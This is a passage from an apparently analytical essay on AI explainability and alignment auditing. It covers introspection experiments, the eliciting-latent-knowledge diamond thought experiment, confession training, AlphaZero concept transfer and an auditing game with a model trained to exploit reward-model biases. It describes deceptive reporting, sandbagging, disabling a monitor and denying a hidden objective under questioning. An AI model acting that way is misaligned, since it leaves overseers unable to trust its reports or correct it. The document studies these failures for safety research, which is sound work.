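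Cheah and colleagues also worried that their records of what influenced each answer came from before training. Since training can change a model's behaviour, they may have been rewarding explanations of how the model used to decide. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about this. Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing, using correct responses worked out from its behaviour before training.

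Suppose the model originally answers A with a hint and B without it, and learns to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. During training its behaviour drifts, and it now answers B either way. A model that only imitated its training examples would still say the answer would change. Guo and colleagues found that the model usually said it would not, which was now true. Where the old and new behaviour differed, its explanations fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for judgements of people who had asked online whether they had behaved badly, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. This happened only if the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Otherwise, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

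Guo and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They copied internal activity from one question to another, a small piece at a time, and recorded how far each copy shifted the answer and how far it shifted the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, which suggests that the model reuses some of the computation behind its answers when it explains them. Some correlation was expected because the model processes the same question in both cases. But the correlation was only 0.53 in the model whose explanations fitted the old behaviour, and the difference is hard to explain unless training had connected answers and explanations more closely. They do not claim that the model has complete access to its own computation.

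### Reporting an injected thought

Anthropic's researchers have tested self-knowledge more directly, by changing a model's internal activity and asking the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they told the model that they might inject a "thought". In some trials they added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters. In the others they added nothing, because otherwise a model that always claimed to detect a thought would get a perfect score.

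Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection correctly and named the concept, and some other models did so less often. Opus reported the injection at the very start of its reply, so it is unlikely to have inferred it from noticing that it was writing about capital letters. However, the researchers warn that the rest of the reply may still have been made up, so a true report can come with false details. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scores such replies by two standards, and a model fails the stricter one if it reports an injected thought but names an unrelated concept.

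This is better evidence of self-knowledge than good predictions are, because the researchers know which concept they put in. But it falls far short of explaining a decision. The model had to report a single inserted concept when asked directly about it, whereas the reasons for a harmful action would be part of its normal computation, and nobody would know what to ask.

### The rare case that matters

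All of these results are averages, which are weak evidence about rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, one of which disables the system that monitors it. If it explains every action accurately except that one, its explanations are 99.99% accurate, and no test of the kind described above would distinguish it from a perfectly honest agent. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* acknowledges that its measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

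It also does not show whether its results would hold for a model with a reason to mislead. None of the models in these experiments had an obvious reason to conceal that a patient's age or an inserted word had affected its answer. A misaligned model would have reason to mislead mainly about its dangerous actions, so thousands of accurate explanations of medical predictions would be little reassurance. Training for faithful explanation does not remove this problem, because researchers can only reward a model for disclosing influences they thought to plant. Cheah and colleagues found that learning to disclose the influence of inserted words transferred only weakly to disclosing the influence of users' opinions, which gives little hope that a model would learn to disclose a hidden goal.

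Introspective coupling offers a possible reply. Guo and colleagues found that a model's explanations continued to match its behaviour after other training changed that behaviour, even without new examples of correct explanations. If a model explains its decisions with much the same machinery that makes them, a false account might take extra work, and an honest one would be the default. But so far the evidence comes from models with no incentive to give false explanations. Later training that rewarded a model for concealing something could teach it to do that extra work.

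Better self-knowledge also creates a risk of deliberate lies. Claude could not have lied about how it adds if it had no idea how it adds. A model that can report its own reasons accurately can also recognize that a report is false and give it anyway. Introspection is therefore necessary both for a trustworthy self-explanation and for a deliberate lie about the same thing.

Until someone can tell these apart, it is sensible to follow the advice in *From Plausible to Actionable* and treat self-explanations as arguments for people to assess, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. This works well for a sum, which anyone can check, and reasonably well for a diagnosis if a doctor has the evidence. It works less well when readers cannot check the conclusion independently, and people often find self-explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong. For fully autonomous systems in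 high-stakes settings, *From Plausible to Actionable* concedes that self-explanations are not enough and calls for monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

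## A thought experiment on training a system to report what it knows

Claude probably gave a false account of its arithmetic because it had no access to how it adds. But a system can also have the relevant knowledge and not report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used a thought experiment about a diamond to show how ordinary training could produce such a system. They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe.

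### The diamond and the camera

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so the AI operates it. The AI contains a predictor, a model that uses the current camera view to predict the video that would follow from a possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search program picks the actions whose video has the highest predicted rating.

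Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake, or makes the camera show a false picture, gets as good a rating as one that stops the thief. If such a sequence is easier to find than a real defence, the search will probably pick it. The owner can install more cameras, but the search may then find a sequence that fools those too.

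The predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its calculations, because it correctly predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft. In this limited sense, it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this latent knowledge by adding a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

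An honest reporter would come close to meeting all four conditions for a useful explanation. The owner would not need to understand how the theft worked, because a plain "no" is enough reason to reject the plan. The answer would come before the AI had acted, and the owner could usually reject one plan among many without losing much. The answer's usefulness therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is true.

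The same difficulty could arise with much higher stakes. In another of their examples, AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and people cannot tell whether it will make tiny drones meant to kill everyone.

### Two reporters that pass the same training

Developers don't know the right answers to the hardest questions, so the obvious approach is to train the reporter on easy ones. The developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does and notice any clumsy tampering. People label each question with the right answer, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. The developers then hope that the reporter will stay truthful when a stronger AI runs the vault.

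At least two very different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into terms that people use. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal. The "human simulator" takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. If $z$ is the predictor's internal state, $v$ the predicted video and $a$ the actions, then

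$$\text{translator's answer} = T(z), \qquad \text{simulator's answer} = H(v, a).$$

As long as people can see everything that matters, $T(z)$ and $H(v,a)$ are the same, so the training questions don't distinguish the two reporters. The two answers differ when a trick hides a theft from the camera, because the theft then appears in $z$ but not in $v$. The translator says that the diamond is gone, while the simulator says that it is safe.

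### A hundred wrong labels

So far the two reporters are tied, but small mistakes by the labellers can put the wrong one ahead. In an invented example, people label 10,000 questions and get 100 of them wrong, always because they mistake a glass copy for the diamond in low light. The translator gives the true answer every time, so it matches 9,900 labels and scores 99%. The simulator also predicts the mistakes, so it scores 100%, and training that uses only the labels will favour it.

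The simulator scores higher than the translator because the labellers' mistakes are predictable. If the labellers had clicked the wrong button at random 100 times, neither reporter could have predicted when, and both would have scored about 99%. More labels from the same people would not close the gap. With a million questions and the same blind spot, the translator would fail to match 10,000 labels and still score 99%, while the simulator would score 100%.

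The thought experiment supports the objection that explanations may be strategic, without assuming any intent to deceive. Training selected the simulator's answers because they agree with what people believe, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if no part of the reporter has a goal of its own, the labellers are sincere and the developers are careful. Evidence that a system has no hidden plans would therefore not show that its reports are true.

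The search for good plans makes this worse. A reporter could be right on average and wrong only about the rare plan that fools both the camera and the people watching. But the search selects the plan with the best rating, so if a deceptive plan is rated best, the AI will carry it out, however rare such plans are.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved more general versions of both results in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. They show that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a training method that does not distinguish between equally successful agents may produce the simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training.

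These theorems are about ideal agents, so they don't show that any existing model is a simulator. They also don't rule out avoiding the problem, because a training method need not be indifferent. It could consider how an agent arrives at its answers as well as whether they match the labels.

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to do this. They thought labelling mistakes were probably manageable. Developers could count an answer as wrong only when people are confident that another is clearly better, have a second AI point out what the labellers might have missed, and recheck the few labels that influence the reporter most. If training also had some built-in preference for the translator, the labels would not have to be perfect. Suppose training minimises

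$$\text{labels missed} + \text{penalty},$$

where the penalty is 20 for the translator and 60 for the simulator. With 100 wrong labels, the translator's total is 120 and the simulator's is 60, so the simulator wins. With only 30 wrong labels, the totals are 50 and 60, and the translator wins. The hard part is finding a penalty that reliably falls more heavily on the simulator.

### Proposed fixes and how they fail

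Christiano and colleagues used a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a situation where it would fail. The situation must be possible but need not be likely. They chose this strict standard because a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning.

One proposal for getting better labels has a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that predicts the observer's beliefs will then contradict the label, but one that predicts what a person would conclude after checking all 100 flaws will match it. This second reporter fails only when a stronger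 AI exploits a physical effect that no person understands, so nobody could have provided a training example of the failure.

AI assistants might help people label harder cases by teaching them about such effects. But explaining knowledge may take far more computation than acquiring it. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Developers who required explanations might fall behind those who did not.

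Another proposal penalises reporters that use a lot of computation. The simulator has to work through a person's whole understanding of the situation, whereas the translator may be able to look up something the predictor has already computed. This would favour the translator unless the predictor's model of the world is so unlike ours that translating it takes more computation than imitating a person. For example, if the predictor represents everything as atoms, even counting the people in a room takes some computation. The researchers did not consider this counterexample conclusive, since a training set with hard enough problems might still give the translator the advantage.

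A more sophisticated version penalises reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor normally has to calculate that the thief takes the diamond before it can calculate what the camera will show, so an honest reporter can use an earlier stage. This can fail if the thief rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe before it calculates whether the thief takes it. The reporter could then use that earlier result to report that the diamond is safe.

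The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then ran a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to compare two situations in which the camera shows exactly the same thing, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A simulator must give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. This would rule out the pure simulator, but a reporter could still give different answers without giving true ones, for example by taking what a person would believe and varying it according to some irrelevant detail of the predictor's state.

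Despite these failures, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The problem also might not arise in practice. The researchers found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would keep answering truthfully, since the predictor has already computed most of what the answers require. Today's language models give some support to this, because they learn a great deal before anyone trains them to answer questions, and later training may mostly strengthen an honest way of answering that they already have. But the earlier training teaches them to predict what people write, which also prepares them well to act as human simulators. The thought experiment cannot settle which tendency is stronger in a real model.

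### Looking for the truth inside the model

If human labels are the problem, perhaps researchers can do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. They turned each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". They then looked for a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal activity and gives each statement a probability, $p^+$ and $p^-$. They chose the probe that minimises

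$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the probe for assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Training the probe requires no true-or-false labels, so labellers' mistakes cannot distort it.

However, other things besides truth behave this way. A person who believes that the diamond is on the pedestal also rejects the claim that it isn't, so a probe that had found "what a person would believe" could score just as well as one that had found the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites a 2023 demonstration that the feature the method picks out may not be the model's knowledge. Probes of this kind are not lie detectors, so their results are best treated as evidence to check against other evidence.

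ARC's later work instead looked for formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. In the vault example, the predictor normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is one in front of it. If researchers could state that reason precisely, they could raise an alarm whenever the predictor predicted a diamond on camera for some other reason, without having to translate the predictor's internal representations into words. Christiano and colleagues had hinted at a similar idea in 2021, when they suggested distinguishing the two reporters by why their answers are consistent.

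The work remains mostly theoretical. David Matolcsi's 2025 post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* lists low probability estimation as one difficulty. This means estimating how likely a network is to do something it almost never does, which is a problem for a method meant to catch rare, dangerous actions.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes returning to training, with evaluators of varying quality. The model learns to respond to each level of oversight, and in use it must respond as if to an ideal evaluator. This is ingenious, but nobody can supply an ideal evaluator during training, so the developers would again be relying on the model to extend a pattern correctly to cases they cannot check.

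### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a simpler approach tested on a real model. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, to write a separate report after its answer. This "confession" lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the answer. The first model can therefore be rewarded for admitting that it cheated on a task without losing the reward it got by cheating.

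OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to induce misbehaviour, such as breaking instructions or exploiting a faulty test. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, not just those where the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI found that most of these failures came from confusion about the instructions or unnoticed mistakes, not from attempts to mislead.

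Another experiment comes closer to the diamond problem, because the evaluator was easy to fool. The model had to write texts with a set number of words per sentence, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after a sentence even when the sentence had a different length, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly 100% of the failures.

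Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the model did not fool the judge twice. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. It will earn more by cheating. When it comes to confess, though, the hard problem no longer matters, and it only has to show how it cheated. If the judge accepts a true confession more than 50% of the time and a false denial only 50% of the time, honesty pays better. More generally, the model has a reason to confess if

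$$P(\text{judge accepts the confession}) > P(\text{judge accepts the denial}).$$

This is a good argument wherever a judge can easily check a fault once someone has pointed it out. It probably covers many dangerous actions too. For example, an agent that has switched off its own monitoring could point to the command it used.

Confessions remove the penalty for admitting a fault but do not give the judge any knowledge it lacks, so they do not cover the hard case in the vault. Suppose the AI has fooled the camera using a physical effect that nobody knows about. A denial fits everything the judge can see, so the judge might accept it 95% of the time. The true confession sounds far-fetched and nobody can check it, so the judge might accept it only 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.) Training would then reward the denial, and the model would learn to predict what the judge will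 believe, as the human simulator does.

The results are still encouraging about how honesty generalises in practice, because the model usually confessed even on test tasks that differed from the training tasks. But the tests gave the model an incentive to misbehave in its answers and little incentive to lie in its confessions. Training may therefore have made it more thorough without making it more honest. Barak and colleagues found that when the model had misbehaved, training mainly made it more likely to record the misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective, rather than express uncertainty about whether it had happened.

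They also found that confessions seemed to get worse on one test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model learned that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures to confess, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these cases as borderline. For an overseer, however, the missing reason is the most important part, since wrong answers alone could mean that the model is bad at the task.

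Confessions also come after the answer, whereas the reporter in the vault would give its warning before the AI acted. Because confessions follow a fixed form, a model might honestly answer everything on the form and leave out a danger that nobody thought to ask about.

A closer test of the original problem would use a judge that knows less than the researchers do. The researchers could plant a way of cheating that the judge cannot detect even when the model describes it, train the model with that judge, and compare the model's confessions with what they know it did. If the model kept confessing when denial earned a higher reward, there would be much less reason to fear that training on human judgements produces a human simulator.

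## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

Even a perfectly honest reporter would be of little use if nobody could follow its reports. Some critics think explanation must fail here, because a system much more capable than people may act for reasons too complicated for them to understand. Chess is a good place to examine this objection, since computers have outplayed the best human players for decades.

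DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

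### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out continuations. After a search, it has one preferred line of play and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea corresponds to a list of weights $v$ on the network's internal activity. They recorded the activity $z_t^+$ at each step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ at the same step of a worse line, then looked for weights such that

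$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t,$$

using as few non-zero weights as possible. In an invented example with only three numbers, the activity is (2, 1, 5) in the good line and (2, 4, 1) in the bad one. The weights (0, 0, 1) give scores of 5 and 1, so the third number may carry the idea behind the good line. For ideas that a player tries to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is the other way round.

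To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had an expected score of about 61% against the weaker. These positions produced many candidate ideas, which then had to pass two filters.

The first was whether another machine could learn the idea. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that it was learning the idea and not just getting better at chess. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

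The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers kept an idea only if they could reconstruct its weights better from the patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

In one of the resulting positions, most players would use a rook to press the attack on Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This gives Black time to regroup, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

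### Before and after the lessons

Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas, without being told what the ideas were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lessons and 24 of 51 (47%) after them. One of the ideas appears to waste time. White attacks with a bishop, Black pushes a pawn to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to a square it could have reached in one move. But the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved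 none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it, and called the idea "useful" but "not natural".

These gains are encouraging, but four people is a small sample, and the paper describes no control group. The researchers had checked that their machine student learned more from the chosen positions than from random ones, but they report no such comparison for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may have improved only because the lessons prompted them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think world champions, who look for such moves anyway, are less easily influenced by such prompting than weaker players.

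The improvement is also less certain than the paper reports. Of 13 ideas, the grandmasters did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If each idea counts as one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but Schut and colleagues are right to call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

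The experiment is also a better test of whether grandmasters understood the ideas than of whether those ideas explain AlphaZero's choices. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, even without knowing why AlphaZero chose it. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero might prefer a line for many reasons and that a plan may combine several ideas, whereas their method looks for a single idea.

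Still, the study suggests that people can learn some of a superhuman system's ideas. It can't show that they can learn all of them, because the researchers had already discarded the ideas that another machine failed to learn. The students were also in the top 0.004% of ranked players, and an official who has to decide whether a company may release a model is unlikely to be as good at judging the model's plans as these players are at chess.

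### Accurate or understandable

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that there are limits in principle to explaining a superintelligent system's decisions. He claims that for some decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that for some, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

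He illustrates the first claim with a neural network that uses a hundred facts about a person to decide on a loan. Listing every fact and weight just copies the network, which helps nobody. An explanation that gives only the one or two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

An explanation can be accurate without being complete. Suppose a network scores a loan applicant on a hundred facts, including her income and savings. She needs 100 points and has 60, and the other 98 facts could have added at most 10 more. The lender can truthfully tell her that only a higher income or more savings would have got her the loan, even though this short explanation leaves out most of the network. So Yampolskiy goes too far when he concludes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate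 and understandable. But if all hundred facts had contributed about equally, no short list would explain the decision, and the lender would have to choose between accuracy and understandability.

He also argues mathematically that explaining is a kind of compression, since a useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No method can compress everything without loss. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (counting the empty one), so at least one of the eight can't be shortened. This is correct, but it only proves that some strings can't be compressed, not that a trained network is one of them. An explanation of one decision also doesn't have to contain enough information to rebuild the network.

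Yampolskiy also treats the ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was right. For example, a chess program might explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. Gödel showed that some mathematical truths can't be proved, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions can't be explained. But proving that a move is good is different from finding out why the program chose it, and someone worried about a system's goals needs to know why. A network's choice of a move is a finite calculation that engineers can rerun and experiment on, so Gödel's theorem doesn't stop them from looking for its causes.

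What remains is the gap in ability, which I think is his best argument.

 

He says a superintelligence explaining itself to the cleverest human would be like a scientist explaining quantum physics to a small child. He claims only that some decisions are beyond human understanding, so the grandmasters' gains can't refute him. But they are evidence against the more pessimistic view that people can learn nothing from a superhuman system's reasons.

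A system could restrict itself to decisions that it can explain, but Yampolskiy opposes this because the decisions would be worse. Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues (2021), in *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems*, similarly argue that rejecting every solution people don't fully understand would waste much of what AI can do. Their example is move 37 by the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which seemed unintelligible at first but later looked ingenious. However, a bad move in Go can at most lose a game. Where a mistake could be irreversible, a somewhat worse plan that people understand may well be the better choice.

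### One question instead of a full account

Safety may not require a full explanation. An overseer approving an AI system's plan might only need to know whether the system intends harm, just as the owner of the vault only had to know whether the diamond was still there. Similarly, someone who can't follow AlphaZero's strategy can still find out whether it involves giving up the queen.

This is a good reply to Yampolskiy's dilemma, but a short answer can be hard to establish. One step that disables the monitoring may justify a "yes", but a "no" covers the whole plan and everything behind it, so the overseer needs some reason to believe that nobody has missed anything. If she relies on the system's own answer, she again faces the problem of dishonest reporters. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could tailor false explanations to a listener's limitations, and that people who get used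 to accepting answers without explanations would not notice when the answers became manipulative. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related warning from Hibbard that people who can't comprehend such systems' thoughts can't work out how conflicts of interest are affecting them.

The question may also be the wrong one, because a system could cause a disaster without intending harm if its plans don't account for what people mean by "harm".

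### Concepts that may not match ours

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider whether AI systems could have concepts that human languages can't express. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and identifies a crucial factor that fits no human category. It gives some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure as examples.

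The two philosophers suggest two ways communication might still be possible. The first is "bridging", which means finding a human concept that corresponds closely enough to the alien one. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain while "I am in pain" reports it, but a listener who treats one as the other will usually understand well enough. The second is "integration", in which people acquire the alien concept themselves. Inventing a word that means "whatever the system detects when its red light flashes" isn't enough for this, because people could use the word without understanding what the system detects.

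The grandmasters in the chess study learned from examples, which is a form of integration. The researchers also did something closer to bridging by mapping how AlphaZero's ideas relate to ones chess players already have names for, such as control of space.

There is some evidence that machine concepts are less alien than they might be. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero was never trained on human games. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably share even more of our concepts.

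Cappelen and Dever discuss existential risk using a version of Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. Developers can't give this rule to a system that has no concept of injury or harm. Cappelen and Dever therefore think people must settle whether a system's concepts are alien before they can even think about aligning its goals with ours. They suggest that researchers could still apply the rule by looking for a concept in the system that depends on facts about human flourishing, or plays a similar role to our concept of harm. On explainable AI, they conclude that legal rights to an explanation, which are already hard to satisfy, become harder to satisfy if a system's concepts may be alien. They add that their own proposals only begin to address these problems.

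They are probably too strict about the order of work, since researchers can test how a system applies "harm" to particular cases without first settling what its concepts are. But an approximate match between its concepts and ours is less reassuring for safety than for conversation. A system's nearest concept to harm might cover death and injury but not the gradual loss of people's say over their own future. The system would agree with us in nearly every ordinary case, and an explanation in terms of "harm" would seem clear. The difference would matter only when the system considered a plan that took away people's influence without killing or injuring anyone.

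### Understanding and checking

People can sometimes trust a conclusion without understanding the reasons for it. In Yampolskiy's example, a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. If Black had three possible replies at each turn, there would be $3^{11} = 177{,}147$ lines to examine. Nobody could keep them all in mind, but a simple program could check them quickly. To trust the result, the player would need to understand only the rules of chess and what the program had checked.

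Mathematicians can do the same with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof can write proofs in Lean. A mathematician can rely on such a proof without following the argument, provided that the formal statement means what she thinks it means.

Checking a proof reduces how much people have to understand, but they still have to understand the statement it proves. "White can force checkmate in 12 moves" has an exact meaning, but there is no agreed formal statement of "This system will not seize power." To write one, somebody would have to define power, decide how long the guarantee should last, and describe the world in which the system will act, including the people it might persuade. If the definition covered only control of computers, the proof could be valid and the system could still gain control of a government through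 its advice.

Other AI systems could help people check what they can't follow, but people would then have to trust those systems too. Engineers can also prove narrower statements, for instance that a program can never change the file containing the rules for monitoring it, as long as the hardware works as specified. Such a proof would be valuable, though it wouldn't stop an agent from persuading an employee to change the file.

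## An audit of a model with a planted hidden objective

Nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden goal, so developers have to look for one. If an alignment audit finds nothing, either the model has no hidden goal or the auditors missed it. To learn how often auditors miss hidden goals, researchers can plant one in a model and see whether auditors find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an "auditing game" in which one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three teams found the objective. They had access to the model's internals and training data, whereas the fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders (a tool for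 finding features), searches of the training data, and prompts that got around the model's training not to reveal the objective. Access probably mattered a great deal, but four teams are too few to separate its effect from differences in skill.

### Training a model to please its grader

Developers often train chatbots on the scores of a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reward models have biases, and an answer that exploits a bias can score higher without being any better. The audited model's planted objective was to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

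Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, in the same three stages. They first trained it on invented documents describing about 50 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, answers that recommend films, and answers that state the population of any country they mention. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, leaving out five. The model also came to exploit those five, which it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

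Finally, they trained it to resist questioning. This fitted the objective, because one of the biases in the documents was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers in which a model admits that flaws in training influenced it.

In one conversation, the model explained photosynthesis and gave the efficiency of some plants both as 3.5% and as odds of roughly 1:28. When the user asked why, the version from before the last stage of training blamed a bias in the reward models. The final version replied that it simply found this way of expressing probabilities helpful. The final version's answer is much closer to a deceptive explanation than Claude's account of its arithmetic, because the model could state the real reason until the researchers trained it to hide that reason. The example therefore doesn't show that models learn to do this on their own.

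### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A team that can't rely on the model's answers can examine its activity instead. At each word, every layer of the model produces a list of thousands of numbers, which are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites this list, $h$, as a much longer list, $f$, in which almost every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original:

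$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and each column of $W_d$ is that feature's pattern. The second formula adds up the patterns in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts the $W$s and $b$s to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix the length of every pattern at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the patterns longer and the strengths smaller.

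As an invented example, suppose $h$ has only two numbers and is (3, 4) whenever the model writes about chocolate. The autoencoder could rebuild this exactly from the patterns (1, 0) at strength 3 and (0, 1) at strength 4, or from the single pattern (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5. The penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first reconstruction and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours having one feature for chocolate.

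The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers, or more often another language model, read the passages where a feature is most active and write a label for it.

Auditors cannot read every feature because there are far too many, so they have to choose which to examine. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues added up each feature's activity at the marker that opens the model's turn in a conversation, over all the prompts in one of their training sets, and then examined the 20 most active features. One of these was also active wherever the model quoted a country's population, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged people to vote. These habits have little in common except that the invented documents describe them, and the feature was active on those documents too.

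This is good evidence that the model had connected the habits with what it had read about reward models, but weaker evidence that an auditor would have noticed. In the original Llama, the same feature was active mainly on technical writing, including chemistry, so an auditor could not have learned the secret from its label. The researchers also knew the secret before they looked, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not. The teams in the original game had an advantage because their autoencoder had also been trained on the invented documents.

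Another way to narrow the search is to ignore whatever the model has in common with other models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that first reconstructs a model's activity from features shared with a group of reference models, then trains a sparse autoencoder on what is left over. In the test, researchers had given two models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. Suppressing what the method found reduced the share of answers that expressed the objective from 100% to zero. This shows that the method had found a cause of the behaviour, but people would soon notice a model that keeps recommending the same dessert even without the method.

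### Questions, tricks and training data

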